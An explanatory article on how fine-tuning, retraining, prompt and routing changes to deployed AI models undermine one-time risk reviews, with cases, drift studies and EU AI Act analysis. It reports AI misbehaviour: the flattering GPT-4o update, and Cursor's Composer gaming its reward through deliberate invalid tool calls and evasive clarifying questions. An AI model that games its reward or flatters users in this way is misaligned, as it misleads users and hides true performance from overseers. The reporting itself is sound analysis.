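# Continuous fine-tuning and retraining of deployed AI models: the problem for risk review

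## How deployed AI systems change and what a review examines

Continuous fine-tuning and retraining means training an AI model further after people have started using it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a smaller dataset to fit it to a task, field or style. Retraining trains all or part of a model again on newer or corrected data. Companies' reasons for doing both include updating stale knowledge and reducing costs. Both complicate risk review because a risk assessment, audit or regulatory approval describes one version of a system, and a different version may be in use months later.

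Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, changed after it was tested. Researchers built it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. They let it choose only among answers they had written beforehand, because they judged that generative AI was not ready for these patients. They tested that version, and Becker's Behavioral Health's *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down AI chatbot* mentions a randomised trial with 700 women. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a generative AI feature that composed new answers. In May 2023 Tessa told a woman with a long history of eating disorders to aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took it offline within a day of receiving screenshots of the advice, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

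The head of Cass said that NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would have refused it. The parties also disagreed about an earlier complaint, from October 2022, over advice to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said the wording came from the pre-written script, but the psychologist who had helped lead the research team denied that her team wrote it. A dated record of versions, with the text each could produce, would probably have settled the matter. Even if the trial was sound, NEDA could learn little from it about the chatbot that people used in 2023.

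### Who can change a model, and who hears of it

Cass both supplied Tessa and changed it. In other cases, the customer makes some of the changes, or there is no outside supplier, and these two situations are worth distinguishing.

Suppose a bank buys access to a language model and fine-tunes it on its own correspondence. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and the company that develops and supplies the model is the provider. The bank chooses the fine-tuning data and writes the instructions, so it knows when those change. The provider still controls the underlying model and, if it hosts the service, all the systems that run it. The provider does not know what the bank's risk assessment concluded, and the bank learns of the provider's changes mostly through notices.

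Those notices cover retirements best. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises customers at least six months' warning for generally available models and three for specialised variants, though preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised at least 60 days. A fine-tuned model lasts only as long as its base model. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and recommended newer base models, leaving customers to adapt and test a replacement. OpenAI is also winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on January 6, 2027. They can then keep using a fine-tuned model until its base retires, but they cannot correct it by training it again on that platform. A deployer that runs a downloaded open model on its own machines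 avoids these retirements and training limits, because nobody outside can replace its copy. The original developer may never learn what the deployer did to the model.

A company that retrains its own model controls the data, weights, filters and release date, and its engineers know what changed. Customers and regulators know only what the company chooses to announce, and its own risk department may know no more than they do if the engineers don't report the change. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described a much faster cycle in which it collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions, turns them into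 a training signal and produces a new version of its Composer model every five hours.

The two situations can overlap. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from another company, and then did extensive training of its own. A reviewer of Composer 2 would need to ask about both Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training.

### What training does to a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to give a probability for each possible next token. Training changes the numbers. Software runs an example through the model, measures how far the output falls from the desired one (the loss, *L*), and calculates for each weight *w* whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. It then moves the weight a little way in the direction that lowers it:

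*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η sets the size of the step. The software repeats this step over many examples. Each behaviour, such as not recommending diets, depends on many weights, and the same weights also affect other behaviours. Engineers therefore generally cannot tell what an update did by looking at the changed weights, and have to test the model instead.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and produces a complete new copy of the model. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a table of weights *W*, the adapter supplies two smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and the system computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, meaning *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4%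 as many. An operator can attach, remove or swap an adapter without changing the base model, and one base model can serve many customers, each with their own adapter. A review record that lists only the base model therefore omits the part the deployer trained.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate ideal answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. Engineers can apply reinforcement learning to all the weights or only to an adapter. OpenAI uses supervised fine-tuning first and then reinforcement learning. Its ratings combine several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour by counting one signal more heavily, without adding any new example answers.

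### Changes that leave the weights alone

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) represents a model as *P*θ(*d* | *c*), the probability of an output *d* given the weights θ and the context *c*, which is everything the model receives at that moment. A change in *c* can change the output even if θ stays the same. The software that runs the model can also change the output.

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort changes to deployed systems into three layers. The model layer consists of the weights. The system layer consists of the components around them, such as instructions, filters and routing. The surface layer covers differences between ways of accessing a model, such as a public chatbot and the programming interface (API) that companies build on. They argue that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

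The system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message, is the easiest of these to change. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line after four days. Anthropic describes the episode in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

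Safety filters are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same OpenAI model behaves differently on the two services. Retrieval supplies the model with documents to answer from. If a hospital replaces the treatment guidelines in its assistant's library, the assistant's advice changes even though the model is the same.

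Routing determines which server or model handles a request. In August 2025, a fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company balanced its traffic.

Numerical precision, the number of bits a computer uses for each number, is a borderline case. Storing weights in fewer bits saves memory but rounds them, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as a model-layer change even though it involves no training. The precision of the calculation can also change while the stored weights stay the same. At Anthropic, mixing 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic had sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. The August 2025 repair exposed a separate bug that made the routine for selecting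 the most probable tokens return completely wrong results for some requests.

### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with its own identifier. An alias is a name that stays the same while the version it refers to changes. A deployer that connects to an alias gets each new version without changing its own software.

Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat from May 2024 while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the alias chat-latest appeared on May 5, 2026 and moved to newer models on May 28, June 24 and August 6. OpenAI advises customers to use a different model for production work. Anthropic gave similar advice in its *Models overview* in 2025, when it usually moved its aliases within a week of a new release.

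A reviewer cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6 is itself a snapshot. Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind an identifier stay the same, but it may change the request router, the safety filters and the procedure for selecting tokens, and it warns that small differences in behaviour can follow. In March 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images and kept the model's name. The fix presumably helped nearly everyone, but a deployer that had tested image handling in the eight days between the model's release and the fix had tested a slightly different system from the one it was then using.

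### What a review examines

Reviews vary by sector, but most follow a similar order. Reviewers first describe who will use the system, for what, and whom it could harm. They then test the system against that description. Someone with authority approves it, often with conditions, and after release the organisation monitors complaints, errors and incidents.

OpenAI's account of its process in 2025 illustrates the testing step. Staff tested a new version on standard questions in mathematics, coding and conversation. Experts also talked to it, and safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Finally, the company gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. A deployer that buys a model usually sees only the published part of this testing and adds tests of its own.

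All of this assumes that the model tested is the model in use. Outsiders lack a way to connect the model in an evaluation report with the model that answers a request. Abraham and Bucknall call this missing link a chain of custody, a term from the handling of evidence. Monitoring does not remove the need for this link. If complaints rise in June, the operator can't tell whether the original test missed something unless it knows whether the system changed in May.

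The assumption has some basis. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most language models do not learn while in use, because training on new tasks tends to damage skills learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Models therefore change in steps, and a reviewer can in principle examine each one, though Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves very little time to do so. Goemans and colleagues expect more difficulty if developers solve the forgetting problem and models begin to learn continually, since a model that was safe on release could then lose its safety training by accident or through data that a malicious user planted.

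### Performance and alignment

An update can worsen a system's performance or its alignment, and the two need different tests. Performance is how well the system does its task, measured, for example, by the share of questions it answers correctly. Alignment is whether it behaves as its developers and users intend, which includes refusing dangerous requests and telling people things they would rather not hear.

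OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well on most of the company's tests, and the users who tried it in advance liked it. It also flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the signal that had held such behaviour in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested specifically for flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

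OpenAI meant GPT-5.3 Instant to answer faster and with fewer needless caveats, according to the *GPT‑5.3 Instant System Card* (2026). The Decoder reported that the new version cut false statements by up to 26.8% in answers that drew on web searches. It also refused fewer harmless requests. A deployer that measured only accuracy would have recorded an improvement, but in OpenAI's safety tests the model did worse than its predecessor on self-harm and prohibited sexual content. Whether users were worse off is less clear, because OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm when it tried the model on live traffic.

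The four main views on how review should deal with such changes are to repeat it after every significant change, to approve a defined range of changes in advance, to keep each version fixed until its user has tested the next, or to supervise the organisation that makes the changes instead of each version. Much of the disagreement between them depends on three questions of fact: whether a small amount of training can have a large effect, whether tests at each update catch the harm, and whether customers and regulators can tell that a model has changed.

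## Why operators retrain and update so often

The case for frequent updating is that an unchanged model can become riskier as the behavior of borrowers, patients and fraudsters changes. A version that deserved approval in January may be more dangerous by December than an updated one. If so, slow review also creates risk for the people who depend on the old version until the new one is approved.

### Data drift

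Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how those inputs relate to the right answers. Suppose a lender's model gives salaried borrowers a 5% chance of default and self-employed borrowers a 20% chance. For 800 salaried and 200 self-employed borrowers, it predicts 40 + 40 = 80 defaults, and 80 happen. The next year the lender has 500 of each. The model predicts 25 + 100 = 125 defaults, and 125 happen. The inputs have drifted and the lender loses more money, but the model is as accurate as before. In the third year the mix returns to 800 and 200, but a recession doubles both default rates, so 160 borrowers default while the model still predicts 80.

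The model still ranks the borrowers properly. Researchers usually measure ranking by the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The lender's model scores 0.66 in the first year and 0.68 in the third, so a lender that watched only this number would see a slight improvement while defaults ran at twice the forecast. The model failed on calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

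Sometimes experts agree to change the definition of what a model predicts. In 2016, international guidelines replaced a definition of sepsis based on signs of inflammation with one based on failing organs. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one, according to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

### How fast unchanged models age

The lender's problem also appears in real data from a hospital in Western Australia. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage which patients would need a bed. They tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, the model had an average AUROC of 0.875, slightly better than on its training data, but its forecast of the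 beds needed each day was off by an average of 7.4. Retraining every six months cut that error to 4.0 beds. Retraining every three months did no better, with an error of 4.5. Under both schedules, the bed error still rose gradually over the years. Williams and colleagues point out that each retraining used the whole history, so recent changes, such as the state's first large COVID-19 wave in early 2022, may have had too little influence on the model.

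For suicide risk, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) measured ageing over a longer period, using records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Its measure is the share of a fresh model's advantage over guessing that an older model has lost:

(AUC of fresh model − AUC of old model) / (AUC of fresh model − 0.5)

If a fresh model scores 0.80 and an old one 0.75, the loss is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%. Models trained on a single year's patients lost more than 17% after eight years. The paper's method, which draws selectively on earlier years and accounts for plausible future shifts, lost 7.65%. The need for retraining therefore depends partly on how the developer built the model.

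In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), Rahman and Tabassum compared retraining policies on a dataset of 1.35 million loans. A model trained on loans made before 2010 averaged an AUC of 0.608 over the next nine years, and retraining it every year raised the average to 0.661. A third policy acted only when measures of drift crossed set thresholds. It retrained once and recalibrated twice (adjusting the probabilities without changing the ranking), and reached 0.641, about 60% of the gain. Both results probably overstate the gain slightly, because the thresholds were chosen using the same nine years, and yearly retraining assumes the lender already knows how last year's loans turned out. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) puts the wait for true outcomes at 12 to 36 months in credit and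 30 to 180 days in fraud.

The fraud evidence is more mixed. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) tested a detector that flags unusual card transactions without having been trained on labelled frauds. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined. A second model, trained on labelled frauds, showed no significant drop, although more than half of the input features had shifted in each period. An operator that retrained whenever the inputs drifted would have replaced this second model even though its performance had not measurably fallen. Ozechi also found that explanations produced for the old detector fitted its replacement less well than fresh explanations did, which matters to a bank that has to justify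 blocking a payment.

Some of a model's apparent decline over time comes from the metric used to measure it. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* reports that its model's PR-AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.777 over twelve months. PR-AUC depends on how common denials are, and they had fallen from 45% to 33% of claims. The model's ordinary AUC fell by only 0.035. The fraud rate also changed in Ozechi's data, so part of the fraud detector's decline may have the same cause.

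Other models degrade little over time. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that a Hong Kong intensive-care model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.852, against 0.878 for one trained on 2017 data. The best version used data from 2013. By contrast, *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model for predicting which mobile customers were about to leave, which missed its targets after about five months. Its alarms had become much less precise, and the usual drift indicators did not explain why. Because models degrade at such different rates, a fixed retraining schedule is hard to justify from general evidence. Operators have to measure their own models against real outcomes, checking calibration as well as ranking.

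### Outdated knowledge, and when retrieval will do

A language model takes most of its facts from text that its developer collected up to some date. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) says that even GPT-4 and Gemini perform worse as time passes, and argues that training such models costs too much for frequent retraining to be practical. The cheaper options are to fine-tune on the new facts, or to leave the weights unchanged and supply the facts in the prompt, in stored notes or through retrieval from a library of documents.

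*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight updating methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the researchers updated the model three times using 500 facts that had changed between successive monthly copies of Wikipedia, and also tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA, which rewrites the system prompt by trial and error and leaves the weights unchanged, did best on the changed facts, scoring 0.24 out of 1 after the third update. Its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. A fine-tuning method designed to limit forgetting had a larger drop on the unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. One reinforcement learning method, GRPO, learned some new facts without losing the old ones.

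The results reversed when the model had to learn a slow trend. It was trained on companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, to predict from each report whether the company's shares would rise over the next 30 days. The fine-tuning method that had corrupted old facts raised accuracy on future years from near 50% to about 62%. Prompt rewriting got worse on future years because the rules it added were generic or fitted only the recent past. All these results come from one small model that scored low throughout, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models.

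Retrieval or stored notes can replace retraining when someone can write down the change, such as a new drug dose, a repealed law or a different price. They are much less useful when the change consists of many small shifts in how inputs relate to outcomes, as in the lender's recession, or when the model lacks a skill.

Using retrieval instead of retraining reduces the need for review but doesn't eliminate it. Earlier tests of the underlying model remain more useful because its weights have not changed, and an operator can undo a bad change by removing a document. But the reviewer now has to ask who can edit the library, whether anyone keeps dated copies, and what happens when a document is wrong. Operators also need to retest old answers even when only the prompt has changed, since GEPA lost accuracy on facts that had not changed.

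Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University propose, in *In-Cell Learning*, a way to keep the released file fixed while the model goes on learning. They argue that the main drawback of continual learning after release is "loss of certification", more than computing time, because ordinary training produces a different file from the one reviewers approved. A compressed model stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, so each code covers a range of values. They train each weight only within its range, so rounding the updated weights gives back the released file. An operator can also subtract the update at any time.

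Liu and colleagues wrote 83% to 99% of a set of real facts into published models. The updated model is still a different function from the released one, and they do not claim that the old validation covers it. In one long sequence of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points. A reviewer would gain a fixed baseline and a reliable way to return to it, but would still have to test the updated model that people use.

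### Repairs, rivals and retired base models

Faults create the most urgent updates. If one conversation in 10,000 sets off dangerous advice and a service handles a million conversations a day, each day of delay exposes another 100 people. OpenAI's retirement policy allows less than the minimum notice when safety or compliance concerns require it. Security holes are urgent too. Once users find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, they can share it within hours, and a six-week review leaves the model exposed in the meantime. Hurried repairs are also risky, as Anthropic found in August 2025 when one fix exposed a second bug. If the previous version was sound, restoring it is usually safer than a new patch because the operator already has test results for it.

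Competition gives operators a reason to update even when nothing is broken. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, built its own model by further training an open one, Qwen3.5-397B. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report that the work took three months from the first experiments with Qwen. The average score across their benchmarks rose from 73.0 to 78.5, a gain they compare to as much as seven months of progress at the leading AI companies. The final training run cost less than $450,000. They put total development at about $40 million, but most of that went on research and engineering that the company can reuse, and they expect later rounds to go faster. A firm in that position has little reason to stop at one update, and a rival that stays on last year's model falls behind.

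The gain was uneven, and a law firm choosing by the average score would miss the declines. The score on a benchmark of legal work by AI agents rose from 70.6 to 85.7, but the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9 and a robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3.

Base-model retirement can force retraining on a customer that wanted no change. The customer's data may be stable and its fine-tuned model may work well, but the supplier is about to switch off the base model. The customer must then fine-tune a successor on its old training examples, repeat its tests and reset any thresholds it had tuned to the old model's scores. Some of the examples may have corrected faults that the successor does not have.

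OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning makes even that route harder. The company first closed the service to new organisations, then to customers that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, according to Tessl, which sells tools for AI-assisted programming. OpenAI told developers that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, so fewer customers need fine-tuning. That may well be true for many of them, but a customer that replaces a fine-tuned model with a new base model and a long prompt has built a new system, and the old test results do not apply to it. In February 2026 Microsoft gave its own customers more time by extending training for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which hundreds of them were using, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026).

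### When retraining makes a model worse

The argument for frequent retraining depends on newer data being better, but newer data can be worse if the model's own decisions helped produce them.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance is above 10%, so the patient goes without it and dies. Other transplant patients are refused ECMO for the same reason and also die. After the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't tell because it no longer uses ECMO on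 these patients.

Retraining can also make a model worse. If a model warns of septic shock and doctors prevent it, the records show a high-risk patient who came to no harm. Retraining on such records teaches the model that the warning signs are less serious than they are. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation in which a model predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. A mortality model created after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15%, so one model's influence on care can distort the training data of another. These figures depend on how often the simulated doctors acted on a warning and how well their treatment worked, and results in a real hospital could be better or worse.

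Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove with a very small example that retraining on such incomplete data can make a model worse. Suppose 90% of applicants are of type A and 10% of type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which cannot be negative. Raising θ raises the score of type B and lowers the score of type A by the same amount. If the lender saw every outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0, which treats the two types alike. But with any θ above zero, the lender accepts only type B. Those applicants all repay, so retraining pushes θ as high as it can go. The model then predicts default for type A as confidently as its design allows, although all of them would repay.

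A real credit model has more freedom than this and usually wouldn't fail so completely. In a fuller lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues got much closer to the right model by assuming the worst case for rejected applicants, within limits estimated from similar people the lender had accepted. Those limits depend on how sharply repayment varies between similar applicants, which a lender can't learn from accepted cases alone. It can find out by accepting a few applicants at random, but some of those loans will go bad.

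Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt supposes that an outcome has two parts, one that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, and one that the model's own prediction causes, since a platform shows people the videos it expects them to watch. If *s* is the stable part, β the strength of the feedback and δ a penalty on large predictions, each retraining turns the old prediction *f* into

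*f*(new) = (*s* + β·*f*(old)) / (1 + δ)

Suppose *s* = 1 and the model's influence is strong, with β = 2. Without a penalty, the predictions run 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and keep growing. With a penalty of δ = 4, they run 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.312 and settle at one third. The size of the predictions is still wrong, but if β is the same for every video, a large enough penalty preserves the ranking by quality, however strong the feedback is.

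This reassurance has two limits. The ranking can fail if feedback varies between cases. For example, with the same penalty, a better video with *s* = 1.2 and no feedback settles at 0.24, below the weaker one. Hardt's result also requires that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data with its outcome. A lender that rejects all type A applicants violates that condition, as does a hospital that never gives ECMO to transplant patients. Retraining is therefore safest where the model changes how often outcomes occur, and most dangerous where it determines whose outcomes are observed.

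Human decisions can distort new data in a similar way. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compared ordinary retraining with an update that also added laboratory results. Of the patients who later needed admission but had no laboratory results, 8.0% were in the top-scoring 10% after ordinary retraining and 0.8% after the update. The model had mostly learned that untested patients were probably at lower risk. That is often true, because doctors order tests for people they are worried about, but it is wrong for patients the doctors overlooked.

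### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor's programming tool shows how short the cycle can get when feedback is quick. Its first such system was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how a reward can steer it. In their example, the model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25, so a suggestion has a higher expected reward than no suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. A new Tab model trained with a more elaborate version of this reward made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

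In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the same approach for Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor's systems turn those responses into rewards and use them to adjust all the model's weights. The company then runs the new version through its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if it finds no significant regression. Completing the cycle in five hours helps training because rewards are most informative when they come from the version the company is adjusting. If Cursor ran these cycles back to back, a review committee that met monthly would have about 146 new versions to consider at each meeting.

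Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by assigning them to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the signals used to calculate the reward, so the gains show that training improved what it was optimizing for, but are weaker evidence that the code was better.

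Composer also found two ways to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a failed attempt to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this let it escape the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the second, less obvious exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits and it was not penalized for code it did not write. Without a fix, its rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

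Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want working software and are less forgiving, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument has some merit, because simulated users are hard to build and real users bring problems that no test designer thought of. Feedback reaches Composer within an hour of a suggested edit, but a lender may wait three years for it.

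But the argument depends on users noticing the harm, and Cursor's own example suggests they may not. The company says its monitoring caught the clarifying questions, each of which may have looked sensible to the person who received it. A security hole is even harder to notice. If Composer writes code that runs well but leaks customer data, the user keeps the edit without complaining, and the reward goes up. The people whose data is leaked are not Cursor's users, so they give no feedback. Users may even reward the harm, as they did when they liked the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI had to withdraw. More user feedback does not help with harms like these, so someone has to test for them directly.

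## The case for a new review after each significant change

An approval covers the system that the reviewers examined. If a later version behaves differently in a way that matters, the tests behind the approval no longer apply to the system people are using. This happened with Tessa, which Cass changed after NEDA's trial. On this view, an operator should put each significantly changed version through a new review before releasing it, but may make smaller changes without one. The principle seems sound, but it is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which changes are significant, often before anyone has tested the changed system.

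EU product law has long treated a product as new once it has been substantially changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), Daniel Schnurr's paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, traces the AI Act's rule on substantial changes to the European Commission's guide to product law. Under that guide, a change to a product already on sale is substantial if it creates dangers that the first assessment did not cover, or makes known ones worse, so that the product needs extra safeguards.

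### Substantial modification in EU law

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which are mainly AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in an annex, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider does this itself for most of the listed purposes, but an outside body usually has to assess a medical device. So when a system is reviewed again under the Act after a change, the company that made the change often does the review.

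A substantial modification is a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose, according to the wording reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. Such a change requires a new conformity assessment. A large change can avoid one if the provider planned for it from the start, and the case for approving changes in advance depends on this exemption. CERRE points out that providers therefore have a strategic choice about how much to cover in the first assessment, and that this choice affects who must reassess the system later.

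Deployers can become providers without intending to. A deployer or any other third party takes over the provider's duties for the changed system if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Act does not appear to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider may first hear of it when the modifier asks for documents.

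Under the Commission's guide to product law, a provider need not repeat tests on aspects that a change did not affect, which limits the work of a new assessment. This works well for a machine, where a new blade guard does not affect the motor, but less well for a neural network, where the same weights serve many behaviours. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on changed facts halved a small model's score on facts that had stayed the same. A provider would therefore have to repeat many of its old tests to find out what the change had affected.

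### Recruitment, surgery and a chat assistant

CERRE applies the definition to hypothetical cases. In the first, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would have to complete a conformity assessment for a system it did not build.

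The answer is less clear when the retailer makes only one change, such as extending the system from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, with the same data and functions. CERRE considers a move from one listed purpose to another presumably substantial, but finds the law ambiguous about an expansion within a single purpose.

Or the HR department might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications. The same kind of retraining kept the Australian hospital's bed forecasts more accurate, but it can shift errors from one group to another. Suppose one applicant in five is over 50, and the model starts out 80% accurate for all ages. After retraining, accuracy could fall to 72% for the over-50s and rise to 84.5% for everyone else. Overall accuracy would rise to 82%, and a reviewer who saw only that figure would call the update routine.

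In a third variant, the department adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings. Nobody retrains the model or rewrites any code, but different people get interviews. In a fourth, the vendor replaces the general-purpose language model inside the product with a newer version, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. CERRE says the need for a new assessment depends on whether the first one anticipated such an update. This seems the clearest case of the four for a new assessment, because nearly everything the original tests measured depended on the old model.

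CERRE's hospital case is harder because patients could be worse off even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification. System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications after surgery. System B suggests anaesthetic doses, with more cautious doses for patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward, with tighter alarm thresholds for high-risk patients and looser ones for the rest, to spare nurses false alarms. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output. A's provider then recalibrates A on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update falls within a plan the provider declared in advance.

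Suppose the hospital treats any patient above 10% as high-risk, and the update lowers an 80-year-old's estimate from 12% to 8%. The new estimate may well be right, but C now applies its looser thresholds to this patient, and C's provider tested those thresholds on patients whom the old version of A had rated as low-risk. A nurse may learn of a deterioration later than before, although nobody has changed C. Reviewers would miss this under a rule that has them assess one system at a time. CERRE leaves open who should be responsible for the combination.

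A chat assistant can become high-risk without any technical change. If a company licenses one and builds a tool that ranks CVs with a prepared prompt, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. But if it gives the assistant to all its employees, and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates, it is unclear whether the same applies. It is also unclear when lecturers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions. An assistant that plans and uses tools by itself could take on a high-risk task that nobody had assigned to it. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. There is also no earlier conformity assessment to compare the new use with.

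Many companies try out a new version on some of their users, as Cursor did with Composer 1.5, which can make it unclear when a new assessment is due. The Act exempts testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. If a recruitment vendor sends a tenth of applicants to an updated model, a regulator could treat this as research on a new version or as the release of a modified system. In the second case, the new assessment should have come first. For high-risk systems, the Act does allow such trials under a registered plan, with official oversight and the consent of the people involved.

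### Deadlines and missing guidance

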